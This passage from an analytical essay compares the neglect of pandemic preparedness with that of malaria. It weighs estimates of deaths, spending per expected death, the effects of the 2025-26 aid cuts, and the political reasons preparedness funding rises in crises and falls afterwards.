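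The Center for Global Development describes the result as a lower bound because the simulations exclude laboratory accidents, deliberate releases, diseases spread by insects, and pathogens that scientists don't yet know can infect people. They also exclude deaths that occur after a new disease becomes permanent, as COVID-19 did. But the total could still be too high if the model overestimates the deaths it does include, such as those from influenza, by more than the number it leaves out.

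### Why the estimates differ

Fan and colleagues did not count coronaviruses, which explains part of the gap between 720,000 and 2.5 million. Without coronaviruses, the larger estimate is still 1.6 million deaths from influenza, more than twice their figure.

The rest comes mainly from assumptions about severe pandemics. Fan and colleagues assumed that a pandemic like the one in 1918 would have killed 21 million to 33 million people in 2015, and that one occurs every 100 to 200 years on average. In the simulations of Madhav and colleagues, a pandemic kills at least 22 million people about once every 35 years and at least 68 million once a century.

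The disagreement is hard to settle because historians' estimates of deaths in the 1918 pandemic range from 20 million to 100 million. Fan and colleagues suspect that the low end is far too low, because India alone lost about 14 million people and had only 18% of the world's population. The intensity that Marani and colleagues use, sustained for three years, would kill about 130 million people today. Madhav and colleagues mention a death rate of up to 5%, which would mean around 400 million deaths. Estimates of how many people a pandemic like 1918's would kill today therefore range from 21 million to 400 million, depending on the records used and how much someone expects modern medicine to help.

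Even the toll of COVID-19 is uncertain. Countries reported 5.42 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, while WHO's researchers estimated 14.8 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier trends. In India, the estimated excess was ten times the reported figure.

Whether COVID-19's toll includes unreported deaths affects claims about how often such a pandemic will return. Madhav and colleagues put the chance of another pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2% to 3% a year, and give COVID-19's toll as 6.5 million reported deaths. But in their results, a 2% to 3% annual chance corresponds to roughly 22 million to 35 million deaths, and a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people has a 4.2% annual chance. The comparison makes more sense if it refers to a high estimate of all COVID-19 deaths, including unreported ones.

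The estimates also share people and methods, so their agreement on some points is weaker evidence than it seems. Dean Jamison worked on both the influenza estimate and the simulations. His coauthors on the simulation study all worked at Ginkgo Bioworks, the biotechnology company that ran the simulations, according to the study's first version (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023).

More data will help only slowly. Madhav and colleagues plotted serious outbreaks of animal diseases in people from 1970 to 1995, then extended the period to 2010 and to 2020. Each time, the tail became heavier and the average rose. The researchers think this probably happened both because small samples often miss the worst events and because outbreaks are getting worse. They give no confidence interval for their 2.5 million figure, because the one they could calculate would cover only random variation between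 simulated years and would look misleadingly precise.

### Deaths and years of life beside malaria

All three main estimates exceed malaria's 610,000 deaths a year because they include some pandemics much worse than COVID-19. If every pandemic were on the scale of COVID-19, killing 14.8 million people, and one came every 33 to 50 years, the average would be 300,000 to 450,000 deaths a year. At its present rate, malaria kills 14.8 million people in about 24 years.

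Malaria's toll has also stopped falling. According to WHO, cases rose by 9 million between 2023 and 2024, to 282 million. The death rate among people at risk was lower in 2024 than in 2015, but more people now live in areas where they can catch the disease. In *Statement by Peter Sands on the World Malaria Report 2025*, the head of the Global Fund said the 2025 figures would most likely show more cases and deaths.

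The 610,000 also leaves out the deaths that nets, drugs and other improvements already prevent, which WHO estimates at more than a million in 2024. Additional malaria work could still prevent deaths among the 610,000, but a funder deciding whether to keep existing programmes running also has to count some of that million.

Malaria comes closer to pandemics when we count years of life lost instead of deaths. Of the people Madhav and colleagues estimate pandemics kill in an average year, about 270,000 are under ten, 710,000 are between 20 and 39, and 840,000 are 60 or older. Pandemics then take about 84 million years of life annually, or 34 per death, if an infant who dies loses 75 years, someone aged 20 to 39 loses 45, and someone over 80 loses five, with values in between for other ages.

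If each of the roughly 434,000 African children under five who died of malaria in 2024 lost 70 years of life, and each of the other victims lost 45, the total loss was about 38 million years, or 62 per death. The table below uses the same measure. Its final column covers pandemics that kill only people over 60, which exaggerates the age pattern of COVID-19.

| Estimate | Deaths per year | Years of life lost, all ages | Years of life lost, only over-60s |
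|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, influenza | 720,000 | 25 million | 9 million |
| Reanalysis of historical epidemics | 1.6 million | 55 million | 20 million |
| Madhav and colleagues, respiratory pandemics | 2.5 million | 84 million | 31 million |
| Malaria in 2024 | 610,000 | 38 million | – |

The lowest estimate of pandemic deaths is higher than the number of malaria deaths, but it amounts to far fewer years of life lost. If pandemics killed only old people, even the highest estimate would amount to fewer years lost than malaria. Standard life tables can also overstate the years that elderly victims lost, because some of them would have died soon anyway.

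Future pandemics may well kill younger people than COVID-19 did. Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues point out in *Responding to Pandemic Risk* that pandemic influenza typically hits younger groups harder, and influenza causes almost two-thirds of the deaths in the simulations. The all-ages column is therefore the better guide, though victims' ages could vary greatly between pandemics.

Madhav and colleagues expect pandemics to kill an average of 580,000 people a year in sub-Saharan Africa, almost exactly as many as malaria kills in WHO's African region. Their model gives sub-Saharan Africa nearly five times the age-adjusted death rate of Western Europe and its closest peers. COVID-19 did not visibly follow this pattern. Estimated excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 were 11 per 10,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 18 per 10,000 in the richer region. The researchers attribute the difference partly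 to unreported deaths and Africa's young population. If they are wrong, their estimate of African deaths is too high.

### Whether the natural risk is rising

Many specialists believe pandemics are becoming more likely. Sharma and colleagues write that animal diseases are infecting people more often and with worse consequences, largely because of changes in land use, farming and the wildlife trade. Clearing a forest brings people and livestock closer to wild animals, which gives viruses more chances to cross over.

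Air travel then spreads an infection before anyone notices it. In 2003, one guest at a Hong Kong hotel infected ten other people with SARS, a coronavirus disease. Six of them took international flights, and within days there were outbreaks in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto.

These mechanisms are plausible, but the statistical evidence for a trend is weaker. Sharma et al. and Madhav et al. both cite a 2023 analysis by Amanda Meadows and others, which found that outbreaks caused by a small group of high-priority viruses were growing exponentially. Meadows also co-wrote the simulation study, and several of its authors helped write Sharma's overview, so the two works largely repeat one finding.

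Better detection could explain some of the rise in recorded outbreaks. Laboratories can now identify a new virus and record an outbreak where doctors would once have seen a few unexplained fevers. Much of the evidence for a rise covers only the decades since the Second World War, a period in which diagnosis improved greatly.

Longer records, however, suggest that severe epidemics have become less frequent. In the reanalysis of epidemics since 1600, those that killed at least one in 100,000 people occurred 0.3 times a year in the 17th and 18th centuries, 0.5 times a year in the century before 1945, and 0.1 times a year after that. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu would occur on average once every 91 years at the rates of that time, and once every 400 years at today's. Gaps in the older records can't explain this decline, because adding the missing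 epidemics would make the earlier rates even higher.

Marani and colleagues nonetheless warn that the yearly probability of extreme epidemics could triple in the coming decades. They assume that new diseases will emerge three times as often, in line with an increase recorded between 1940 and 2000, which may partly reflect better detection. Even if the whole increase was real, the average time between pandemics as severe as the 1918 flu would fall only to 127 years, still longer than it was in 1918.

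Infections from animals may have become more common while pandemics became rarer. Vaccines, antibiotics and cleaner water may have stopped many outbreaks from growing, even as people gave new viruses more chances to start them. Madhav and colleagues calculate a 66% chance, over 25 years, of a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people, assuming the risk stays constant. They don't account for new vaccine methods or better surveillance, but still think the true risk is probably higher.

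There have been too few pandemics since 1945 to show which influence is stronger. At a rate of one a decade, we would expect about eight in 80 years. If three came in the first 40 years and five in the next 40, the rate would appear to have risen by two-thirds, but chance often produces a split that uneven. A real doubling of the risk would be serious, but smaller than the three-and-a-half-fold gap between the estimates by Fan and colleagues and by Madhav and colleagues.

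## How much is spent on each problem

Figures for spending on pandemics differ by a factor of more than 5,000, compared with a factor of three and a half for the main estimates of yearly pandemic deaths. The largest spending figure, $230 billion, covers preparedness and response in every country in 2022, including some vaccination programmes. The smallest, $41 million, is what donors in and around effective altruism gave to biosecurity in 2019. Spending on malaria was between the two, at $3.9 billion in 2024.

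### Aid for health and money for malaria

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) tracks *development assistance for health*, the money and help that donors give to improve health in low- and middle-income countries. Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026) presents IHME researchers' estimates from October 2026. They estimate that health aid fell by 12% in 2025, to its lowest level since 2012, and by a further 5% in 2026, for a total fall of 16% over the two years.

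These figures replace an earlier estimate of a much steeper fall. In July 2025, IHME put that year's health aid at $39.1 billion, down 21%, according to Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2025) attributed most of the fall to the United States. IHME expected US health aid to drop by 67%, or more than $9 billion, which would have left roughly $4.5 billion. But the newer estimates show a US cut of $668 million, or 8%, in 2026, which implies that the United States gave about $8 billion in 2025. IHME had to forecast the rest of the year when it made the July estimate.

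The July estimate also implies that health aid was about $49.5 billion in 2024. If IHME has not revised that figure much, the total was about $44 billion in 2025 and $41 billion in 2026.

In *Latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projects a deeper cut. Its main donor countries gave $17.6 billion in direct health aid in 2024, and the OECD expects this to fall by 29% to 46% by 2026. Much of the difference probably comes from what each organisation counts. The OECD figure leaves out the Gates Foundation, which gave 4% more in 2026, and the regional development banks, which gave 32% more.

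WHO's figure of $3.9 billion for malaria includes spending by countries with malaria as well as aid. According to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), the global malaria strategy called for $9.3 billion in 2025, and funding has been flat for a decade.

### Preparedness and response worldwide

In 2021 the G20, a forum of large economies, asked a panel of finance and health experts, the G20 High Level Independent Panel, how the world should pay for pandemic preparedness. South Africa reconvened the panel in 2025, and *Closing the Deal* (2025) repeats its original request for at least $15 billion a year in international funding. The money would go to things that benefit many countries at once, such as surveillance and vaccine research. Part of it would be emergency finance for buying vaccines, tests and drugs once an outbreak has begun, so the figure includes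 response as well as preparedness.

The panel also recommended that each country spend at least 0.1% to 0.2% of its GDP on preparedness and response, which comes to $110 billion to $220 billion a year worldwide, including the $15 billion. It said richer countries should also put 0.5% to 1% of their defence and security budgets, or $12 billion to $25 billion, into biosecurity, surveillance for biological threats and faster development of vaccines, tests and drugs.

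The world as a whole already comes close to the first benchmark or exceeds it. It spent $113 billion in 2016, $267 billion in 2021 and $230 billion in 2022. The panel takes these totals from *Smart spending to combat global health threats* (Penn, Morgan and colleagues, 2025), which combined several data sources to track this spending for the first time. The panel answers that the world spent just over $100 billion a year before COVID-19 and was still largely unprepared. That is good evidence that the money did not buy enough protection, but the problem may have been what governments bought as much as how little they spent.

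Poor countries exceed the benchmark by more than rich ones do. Kalipso Chalkidou, who directs health financing at WHO, reports in the slides *Multilateral Financing for Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) that preparedness and response took an average of 0.65% of GDP in low-income countries in 2022, and about 0.2% in upper-middle-income and high-income ones. In low-income countries, donors paid for most of this and governments covered 27%, or about 0.18% of GDP. These countries still have very little to spend, because 0.2% of a national income of $700 per person is $1.40.

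The panel reports that high-income countries spent $122 per person on preparedness and response in 2022, compared with $2.60 in lower-middle-income countries and $3.50 in low-income ones. The OECD gives different figures for the same year in *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities*.

| Income group | Panel, per person | OECD, per person |
|---|---|---|
| High | $122 | $96 |
| Upper-middle | – | $18 |
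| Lower-middle | $2.60 | $5.50 |
| Low | $3.50 | $3.70 |

The panel cites an OECD report on aid cuts for its figures, but they fit the tracking study by Penn and colleagues, which found that high-income countries spend 30 times as much per person as low-income countries. In the OECD's figures, the ratio is 26.

The panel's figures probably differ from the OECD's because the panel weights countries by population, while the OECD counts each country equally. The United States spent $279 per person in 2023, far above the OECD average of $101, and it has about a quarter of the people in high-income countries, so weighting by population raises the high-income figure. In the lower-middle-income group, a few very populous countries that spend little would lower the figure. If this explanation is right, the panel's figures are better for calculating total spending, and the OECD's are better for describing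 a typical country.

Some of the 2022 money paid for the response to COVID-19. The panel attributes the high totals of 2021 and 2022 to the pandemic without giving an amount, but we can estimate it roughly from earlier years. If spending would otherwise have stayed near $110 billion, the pandemic added $120 billion in 2022, or 52% of the total. If spending would instead have grown from its 2016 level at 2.4% a year, the rate in OECD countries before the pandemic, the pandemic added about $100 billion, or 43%. So COVID-19 probably accounts for around half of the 2022 total. Without that half, high-income countries would have spent about $60 per person instead of $122. Even in 2019, before the pandemic, high-income countries spent over 25 times as much per person as low-income ones.

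What remains is still very broad, because the OECD includes certain immunisation programmes, disease surveillance and national laboratory systems. Chalkidou notes that some of this overlaps with ordinary health spending. A health ministry would pay for much of it even if there were no risk of a pandemic.

### Aid for preparedness, and money for the worst pandemics

Far less is spent through international aid. Apeagyei, Dieleman and colleagues (2023), in *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, found that donors gave low- and middle-income countries $1.8 billion for pandemic preparedness in 2020 and 2021, compared with $37.8 billion for the health response to COVID-19. They put the $1.8 billion at about 12% of the G20 panel's target, but this appears to compare two years of aid with the target for one year, $15 billion. The aid was 6% of the target for two years.

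The estimated average of $0.9 billion a year may be too low. It comes from a keyword search of aid project records, which could have missed a laboratory project whose description never mentioned pandemics. The estimate also predates the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022.

The per-person figures give a larger sum if aid for response is included. About 700 million people live in low-income countries. At $3.50 per person, with donors paying 78%, these countries received about $1.9 billion in aid in 2022. About 3 billion people live in lower-middle-income countries. At $2.60 per person, with donors paying 45%, these countries received about $3.5 billion. The total of $5.4 billion is probably an overestimate, because the 45% is an average across countries and donors pay a much smaller share in a large country like India.

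There is no official total for spending on work aimed at the very worst pandemics. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors in and around effective altruism gave $41 million to biosecurity in 2019. This estimate is old and leaves out governments, whose defence ministries also fund work on biological weapons, so it mainly indicates how small the most specialised part of the field has been.

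### Dollars per expected death

A simple measure of neglect is yearly spending divided by expected yearly deaths, with a lower figure indicating more neglect. For malaria, $3.9 billion divided by 610,000 deaths is about $6,400 per death.

The table below uses the lowest and highest of the main estimates of pandemic deaths, 720,000 and 2.5 million a year. Only 28,000 of the 720,000 deaths are in high-income countries, which leaves about 690,000 elsewhere. If rich countries, which have around a sixth of the world's people, suffer a sixth of the deaths in the higher estimate, about 2.1 million are elsewhere. For the worst pandemics, the low estimate is about 680,000 deaths a year, from the severe influenza pandemics of Fan and colleagues. The high estimate is 1.7 million a year, from the simulated pandemics of Madhav and colleagues that each kill more than 50 million people.

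| What counts as spending | Amount per year | Expected deaths per year | Dollars per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, 2024 | $3.9 billion | 610,000 | $6,400 |
| All preparedness and response, 2022 | $230 billion | 720,000 to 2.5 million | $92,000 to $320,000 |
| The same, near its level before COVID-19 | $110 billion | 720,000 to 2.5 million | $44,000 to $150,000 |
| Aid for preparedness, 2020–21 average | $0.9 billion | 690,000 to 2.1 million | $430 to $1,300 |
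| Aid for preparedness and response, 2022 | $5.4 billion | 690,000 to 2.1 million | $2,600 to $7,800 |
| Philanthropy for biosecurity, 2019 | $41 million | 680,000 to 1.7 million | $24 to $60 |

Malaria is between 7 and 50 times as neglected as pandemics if all spending counts, but pandemics are between 5 and 15 times as neglected as malaria if only aid for preparedness counts. If aid for response counts too, the two are similarly neglected, and which is more neglected depends on the estimate of deaths used.

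The worldwide total is misleading because most of the money protects people who were already fairly safe. High-income countries spent about $150 billion in 2022, or $122 per person. On Fan and colleagues' estimate of deaths there, that is more than $5 million per expected death. Sub-Saharan Africa is a better place to compare the two problems because Madhav and colleagues expect pandemics to kill an average of 580,000 people a year there, about as many as malaria does. If the region's 1.2 billion people have about $3 each for preparedness and response, that is $3.6 billion, or $6,200 per expected death. The worldwide figure for malaria is $6,400. So on the highest estimate of pandemic deaths, the two problems are about equally neglected in the region where nearly all malaria deaths occur.

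Leaving out all spending by rich countries misses some money that also protects poorer ones. A vaccine developed with American government funding can protect people in Malawi if they can get it, although spare hospital beds in Ohio can't. If a tenth of the $150 billion bought research and surveillance that helped everyone equally, adding that $15 billion to the $0.9 billion of aid would raise preparedness spending for poorer countries to between $7,600 and $23,000 per expected death. Malaria would then again be the more neglected problem.

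The $3.9 billion for malaria includes domestic spending, while the preparedness figure counts only aid. If donors supplied two-thirds of the malaria money, malaria aid was about $2.6 billion, or $4,300 per death, which is still well above the $430 to $1,300 per death for preparedness aid.

The figure of $24 to $60 per expected death in the worst pandemics suggests extreme neglect, but it assumes that none of the other spending would help. On the higher estimate of 1.7 million deaths a year, about $11 billion of useful spending would raise the figure to malaria's, and that is only a tenth of what the world spent each year before COVID-19. The worst pandemics may therefore not be more neglected than malaria if ordinary hospitals, laboratories and vaccine factories would be of real use in them. Most of that money can reasonably be left out if those systems are expected to collapse, perhaps because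 hospital staff have no masks that work.

Measuring spending per year of life lost also narrows the gap. Malaria receives about $100 for each year of life lost to it. Preparedness aid comes to about $13 per year of life lost to pandemics on the highest estimate of deaths, and $37 on the lowest. If pandemics killed only people over 60, the figure on the lowest estimate would be about $100, the same as for malaria.

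None of these ratios measures what the next dollar would achieve, because they leave out tractability.

### Clinics and laboratories that serve both

A lot of health spending can't be assigned to one problem. A nurse who tests a feverish child for malaria is also the person most likely to notice that several children have fevers not caused by malaria. A country without working clinics will miss outbreaks however much it spends on sequencing machines.

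Chalkidou uses the example of Xpert machines, which test samples for the genetic material of tuberculosis and can also test for some new pathogens. Her slides list a return of up to $20 per dollar spent on tuberculosis where HIV is common, and up to $2 per dollar from better surveillance, though she marks these figures as unconfirmed. If they are even roughly right, when a donor buys a machine to prepare for the next pandemic, most of the benefit comes from treating tuberculosis.

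Spending that serves both global health and preparedness also distorts the totals. Suppose a laboratory costs $1 million a year and spends 90% of its time on tuberculosis and the rest on new diseases. Counting the full cost as preparedness makes preparedness look too well funded, since only $100,000 pays for work on new diseases. If the full cost is counted under tuberculosis instead, preparedness looks too neglected, because the country now has a laboratory that could identify a new virus.

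Between 2020 and 2022, aid for preparedness and response grew by an average of 32% a year, while aid for basic and primary care, including nursing, fell by 15% a year. Chalkidou asks whether one was crowding out the other, but warns that donors may have relabelled existing projects and that the figures include money for COVID-19. Relabelling an existing clinic project as preparedness would change these figures without changing the work being funded.

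Preparedness is most likely to compete with other health needs for money in the poorest countries. Chalkidou estimates that paying for preparedness and response in full could take 60% of what low-income governments now spend on health from their own revenue. Few health ministers could do that without cutting services such as maternity care, so she recommends projects that also help with existing diseases, along with extra money from finance ministries. The development banks seem to be moving in this direction. In 2026 the regional banks gave $270 million more for health than in 2025, and the World Bank gave $91 million more. IHME's researchers think the increase went mainly to strengthening health systems.

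### Whether the aid cuts changed the ranking

The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 might have made established global health work the more neglected cause. The United States began the cuts in January 2025 and later dismantled USAID, its main aid agency. Congress then limited the cuts, and its bill for the 2026 fiscal year included $9.4 billion for global health, more than experts had expected, according to Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo*. ISGlobal's *The Retreat in Global Development Assistance and its Impact on Mortality* puts the reduction in US development spending for that year at 23% compared with 2024.

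Britain made the largest cut to health aid in 2026, at 37%, or $891 million. Its total aid budget is due to fall to 0.3% of national income by 2027, the lowest share in 25 years. ISGlobal (2026) reports that French and German aid have each fallen by about a third or more since 2023. The OECD expects aid of all kinds to fall by another 6.9% in 2026, to its lowest level since 2014 (*ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term*, 2026). Eight donors gave more in 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts*.

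The organisations that pay for treatments and vaccines now have less to spend. The Global Fund asked donors for $18 billion for its next three-year round. By the end of its November 2025 summit in Johannesburg, they had pledged $11.34 billion, compared with $15.7 billion for the previous round. Most of the effect will come after 2026, so it hardly shows in IHME's figures. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, paid out $447 million less in 2026 than in 2025, a drop of 15%. This drop affects both problems, because Gavi supports malaria vaccination and keeps a fund for responding to outbreaks.

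The best-known estimate of deaths from defunding USAID is by Cavalcanti, Rasella and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions and projecting the effects of defunding on mortality up to 2030*. They compared death rates in 133 countries and territories that received different amounts of USAID money between 2001 and 2021, then projected about 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if most of that money were cut, including 4.5 million among children under five. This averages 2.3 million deaths a year over six years, nearly as many as the highest of the main estimates for pandemics.

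The true toll is probably lower than projected. The projection assumes that cuts as steep as those announced in early 2025 last until 2030, and IHME's newer figures suggest that US health aid fell by about 40% in 2025, not 67%. Countries that received more aid may also have improved for other reasons, which the comparison can't fully account for. But even half the projected toll would be more than a million deaths a year, well above malaria's 610,000. Those deaths would have many causes, including HIV, so only part of the toll is relevant to the choice between malaria and pandemics.

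Governments in poorer countries have replaced some of the lost money. IHME found that 49 of 54 African countries had raised their own health spending. In low-income countries, government health spending per person grew by 8% a year between 2024 and 2026, but the total, including aid, fell by 3% a year. Philanthropists have also added money. Coefficient Giving's $2 billion for malaria over three years averages about $670 million a year, equal to 17% of all malaria funding in 2024.

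Malaria data do not yet show a clear effect from the aid cuts. allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026) reports that cases in the region have risen over the past two years. In Burkina Faso, one of the ten worst-affected countries, reported deaths fell by 44% in 2025, from about 3,500 to just under 2,000, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The same article says child deaths fell by almost 60%, but its figures (over 2,200 to around 1,300) show a fall of about 40%. Reported deaths also leave out people who die at home without reaching a clinic. The aid cuts have made the damage harder to measure by forcing countries to cancel or postpone most of their planned malaria surveys, according to WHO.

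The OECD projects that direct aid for malaria will fall by 60%, one of the largest percentage cuts in health. In the extreme case where all malaria funding fell that far, it would drop to about $1.6 billion, or $2,600 per death. Malaria would then be even more neglected compared with worldwide spending on preparedness and response. But aid for preparedness would still be lower, at $430 to $1,300 per expected death, even without any cuts of its own. In the table, the extreme malaria cut could change the order only for aid that includes response, where the figures already overlapped.

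Donors have also been cutting aid that pays for preparedness. Low-income countries rely on outside money for almost 80% of their preparedness and response spending, a larger share than for health care as a whole. The OECD projects that health aid will fall by 47% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 54% in Uganda, both of which had an active Ebola outbreak when it published the figures in June 2026. Cuts of that size reduce funding for both malaria treatment and outbreak detection, often in the same clinics.

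Pandemic preparedness might get money from defence budgets, a source that malaria lacks. NATO members have agreed to raise defence and security spending to 5% of GDP, and the G20 panel hopes that some of it will pay for biosecurity. The panel admits that five years of similar appeals have produced little. If the money does come, defence ministries will probably spend most of it at home. Pandemics would then look better funded worldwide, but clinics in Congo or Uganda would have few extra resources.

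## Why funding rises in a crisis and falls afterwards

World spending on pandemic preparedness and response more than doubled between 2016 and 2021, then fell by 14% in a year. People who work on outbreaks call this pattern *panic and neglect* because funding surges while a disease is spreading and falls once it stops. A World Bank working group used the phrase in the title of a 2017 report, before COVID-19. If the causes persist, preparedness will probably remain underfunded between crises, and donors can plan for that.

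### From SARS to COVID-19

SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed 774. It prompted research on coronavirus vaccines, but the outbreak ended within months and funders lost interest. By 2016, Peter Hotez and his colleagues in Texas had a SARS vaccine ready to test in people. Hotez told a committee of the US Congress in March 2020 that they had never found the money for a trial. The vaccine might not have worked against COVID-19, but a trial could have shown years earlier whether a coronavirus vaccine of that type was safe.

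The Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed about 11,300 people between 2013 and 2016. Donors had pledged $2.89 billion by the end of 2014, but Karen Grépin calculated in the *BMJ* that only $1.09 billion had reached the affected countries by then. In December 2014 the US Congress approved $5.4 billion, including about $1 billion to help other countries detect and stop outbreaks over the next five years.

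The emergency funding for Ebola soon ran short. When the Zika virus spread in 2016, President Obama asked Congress for $1.9 billion in February, and Congress approved $1.1 billion in September. In the meantime, his administration took about $510 million from the Ebola funds to respond to Zika. By early 2018, with the five-year Ebola money running out, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was planning to reduce its outbreak prevention work from 49 countries to 10.

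COVID-19 produced a much larger surge. Health aid peaked at about $80 billion in 2021, according to IHME, and has since fallen to roughly half that. Very little of the money given at the peak was meant to prepare for the next pandemic.

Governments also announced large preparedness plans. In March 2022 the White House asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years for vaccines, laboratories, surveillance and related work. Congress did not provide the money, though that December it passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which reorganised the responsible agencies.

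The European Union did more of what it had promised. In 2021 it set up the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA) and planned to give it €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. HERA's annual budget fell from about €1.3 billion in both 2022 and 2023 to €0.7 billion in 2024 and less than €0.4 billion in 2025. The total for those four years was about €3.6 billion, or 60% of the planned budget in two-thirds of the time.

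The main new international body was the Pandemic Fund, which gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. In 2021 the G20 panel proposed a fund that would raise $10 billion a year. By June 2026, 28 contributors had pledged nearly $3 billion, according to a Pandemic Fund factsheet. At the proposed rate, the fund would have raised about $36 billion by then.

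The fund also advertises a "portfolio" of $11.5 billion, but only $1.4 billion of this is its own grants. Another $6.1 billion comes from international partners, mostly development banks, and $4 billion from the budgets of recipient countries. *Strengthening Our Defenses Against Global Health Threats* (Basu, 2026) presents this as each dollar of grants unlocking more than seven others. But some of the other money would probably have been spent anyway. If a government already planned to borrow $50 million for laboratories and then won a $10 million grant for the same project, the portfolio would grow by $60 million, but only $10 million of that would be new money.

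By mid-2025, international partners had also paid out just 45% of their share for projects from the first two funding rounds, and the recipient countries 21.5% of theirs. Basu, who runs the fund, points out that most first-round projects were only halfway through and second-round projects had barely begun. The $1.4 billion, which averages about $0.4 billion a year, is therefore the safest figure for what the fund itself has added.

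### Why governments wait for a crisis

Pandemic prevention is a *global public good*, which means it benefits every country, including those that don't pay for it. Suppose a surveillance network costs $100 million a year and prevents $1 billion a year in expected losses worldwide. A country that would suffer 5% of those losses gains $50 million a year, so it would lose money by funding the network alone, even though the world gains ten times the cost. Each country does best by letting others pay, which economists call *free-riding*.

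The Pandemic Fund's finances fit this explanation. The United States accounted for about $700 million of the roughly $2 billion raised by the end of 2024 (The Independent Panel, *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response*, 2025). A large country benefits more, so it has more reason to pay. Most countries have given nothing, although many are too poor to be expected to. In *The power to lead for a safer world*, Sirleaf and Clark (2025) want governments to treat preparedness as a shared investment instead of charity. That could change how finance ministries think about it, but each country would still gain by letting others pay.

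Free-riding explains why spending stays low, but not why it rises and falls. It also doesn't fully explain why Congress rejected the $88.2 billion plan, which would mainly have protected Americans. The rise is easier to explain. Once a pandemic begins, governments spend heavily on vaccines and hospital care for their own citizens, who get most of the benefit.

Successful prevention also leaves little to see. In July 2014 a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, one of the largest cities in Africa. Health workers, many of them from Nigeria's polio programme, traced nearly 900 contacts and stopped the outbreak after 20 cases and eight deaths. Nobody can identify the people who would otherwise have died, so nobody campaigns on their behalf.

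Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread widely. Some recipients developed a rare paralysing illness, the government stopped the programme, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. An official who remembers this case has reason to fear acting too early, even if acting early is right on average.

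Voters seem to reward politicians more for disaster relief than for preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared county votes in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending. The president's party did better where the government had spent more on relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on its vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

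These results concern disasters such as floods and storms, which hit particular counties, so researchers could compare places that received help with places that did not. A pandemic hits everywhere at once. The preparedness budgets were also so small that many voters may not have known about them, and voters might give politicians more credit for a large, visible programme. The study is good evidence that politicians have weak incentives to prepare for disasters, but only indirect evidence about pandemics.

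People also give too much weight to recent, vivid events. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), Justin Gallagher tracked flood insurance across the United States. After a flood, the number of policies in the affected communities rose by about 9%, then drifted back to its earlier level over the following years. The danger had not changed, and a few years without a flood are weak evidence about the chance of a rare one. Likewise, if the yearly risk of a pandemic is 2.5%, there is a 93% chance of going three years without one, so three quiet years are little reason to prepare less.

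Attention to COVID-19 has faded in a similar way. In *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness*, Peltz (2026) reported that wars, disasters and artificial intelligence had displaced pandemics as the main topics at the UN's annual gathering of leaders. The president of the General Assembly said there that it was sometimes easier to pretend COVID-19 had never happened.

Yearly budgets add to the problem because the benefits of preparedness may take decades to appear. Madhav and colleagues estimate a 4.5% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills more than 8 million people. At that rate, a leader with a four-year term has a 17% chance of facing one, so about five out of six such leaders could cut preparedness without suffering the consequences in office. In the United States, Congress can also designate money for a crisis as emergency spending, which is exempt from the usual budget limits,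 while preparedness has to compete for funding with schools and roads.

Lenders see the same pattern. In CSIS's *Financing Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a discussion at a Washington think tank, Amanda Glassman of the Inter-American Development Bank said that government borrowing for health and public spending on health both fell after the pandemic. She thought policymakers felt they had already spent a lot during the COVID years. That is understandable when a government has new debts, but it still has to pay laboratory staff in 2026, however much it spent on vaccine doses in 2021.

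These explanations overlap, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. But they support the claim that the shortfall will not correct itself, because all of them still apply even after a pandemic that killed many millions of people.

### What an outbreak takes from other health work

A crisis also draws staff, money and patients away from treatment for older diseases. During the West African Ebola epidemic, clinics closed, health workers died, and people with ordinary fevers stayed away for fear of infection. A survey of health facilities in Guinea by Plucinski and colleagues found a sharp fall in malaria patients, equivalent to about 74,000 fewer cases seen in 2014. Malaria itself had not declined, so many people with the disease probably went untreated.

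Researchers have had to model the resulting deaths, because few were registered. Walker and colleagues (2015) estimated that if malaria care had stopped completely in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2014, about 10,900 more people would have died of malaria, with a plausible range of 5,700 to 21,400. Parpia and colleagues (2016) assumed that access to care fell by half, and estimated about 10,600 additional deaths from malaria, HIV and tuberculosis. Both figures are close to the 11,300 deaths from Ebola itself, but their accuracy depends heavily on how much care people actually lost.

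Vaccination was also disrupted. Takahashi and colleagues (2015) calculated that 18 months of disruption could lead to a measles outbreak with 2,000 to 16,000 additional deaths. Health workers could still prevent this by vaccinating the children they had missed.

COVID-19 shows how far such warnings can be from the outcome. In April 2020, WHO modelled a worst case in which countries suspended all mosquito net campaigns and access to malaria drugs fell by three-quarters. In that case, malaria would have killed 769,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa that year, about twice as many as in 2018. Most countries went ahead with their campaigns, some delivering nets door to door to avoid crowds. WHO later estimated that disruption caused about 63,000 additional malaria deaths between 2019 and 2021.

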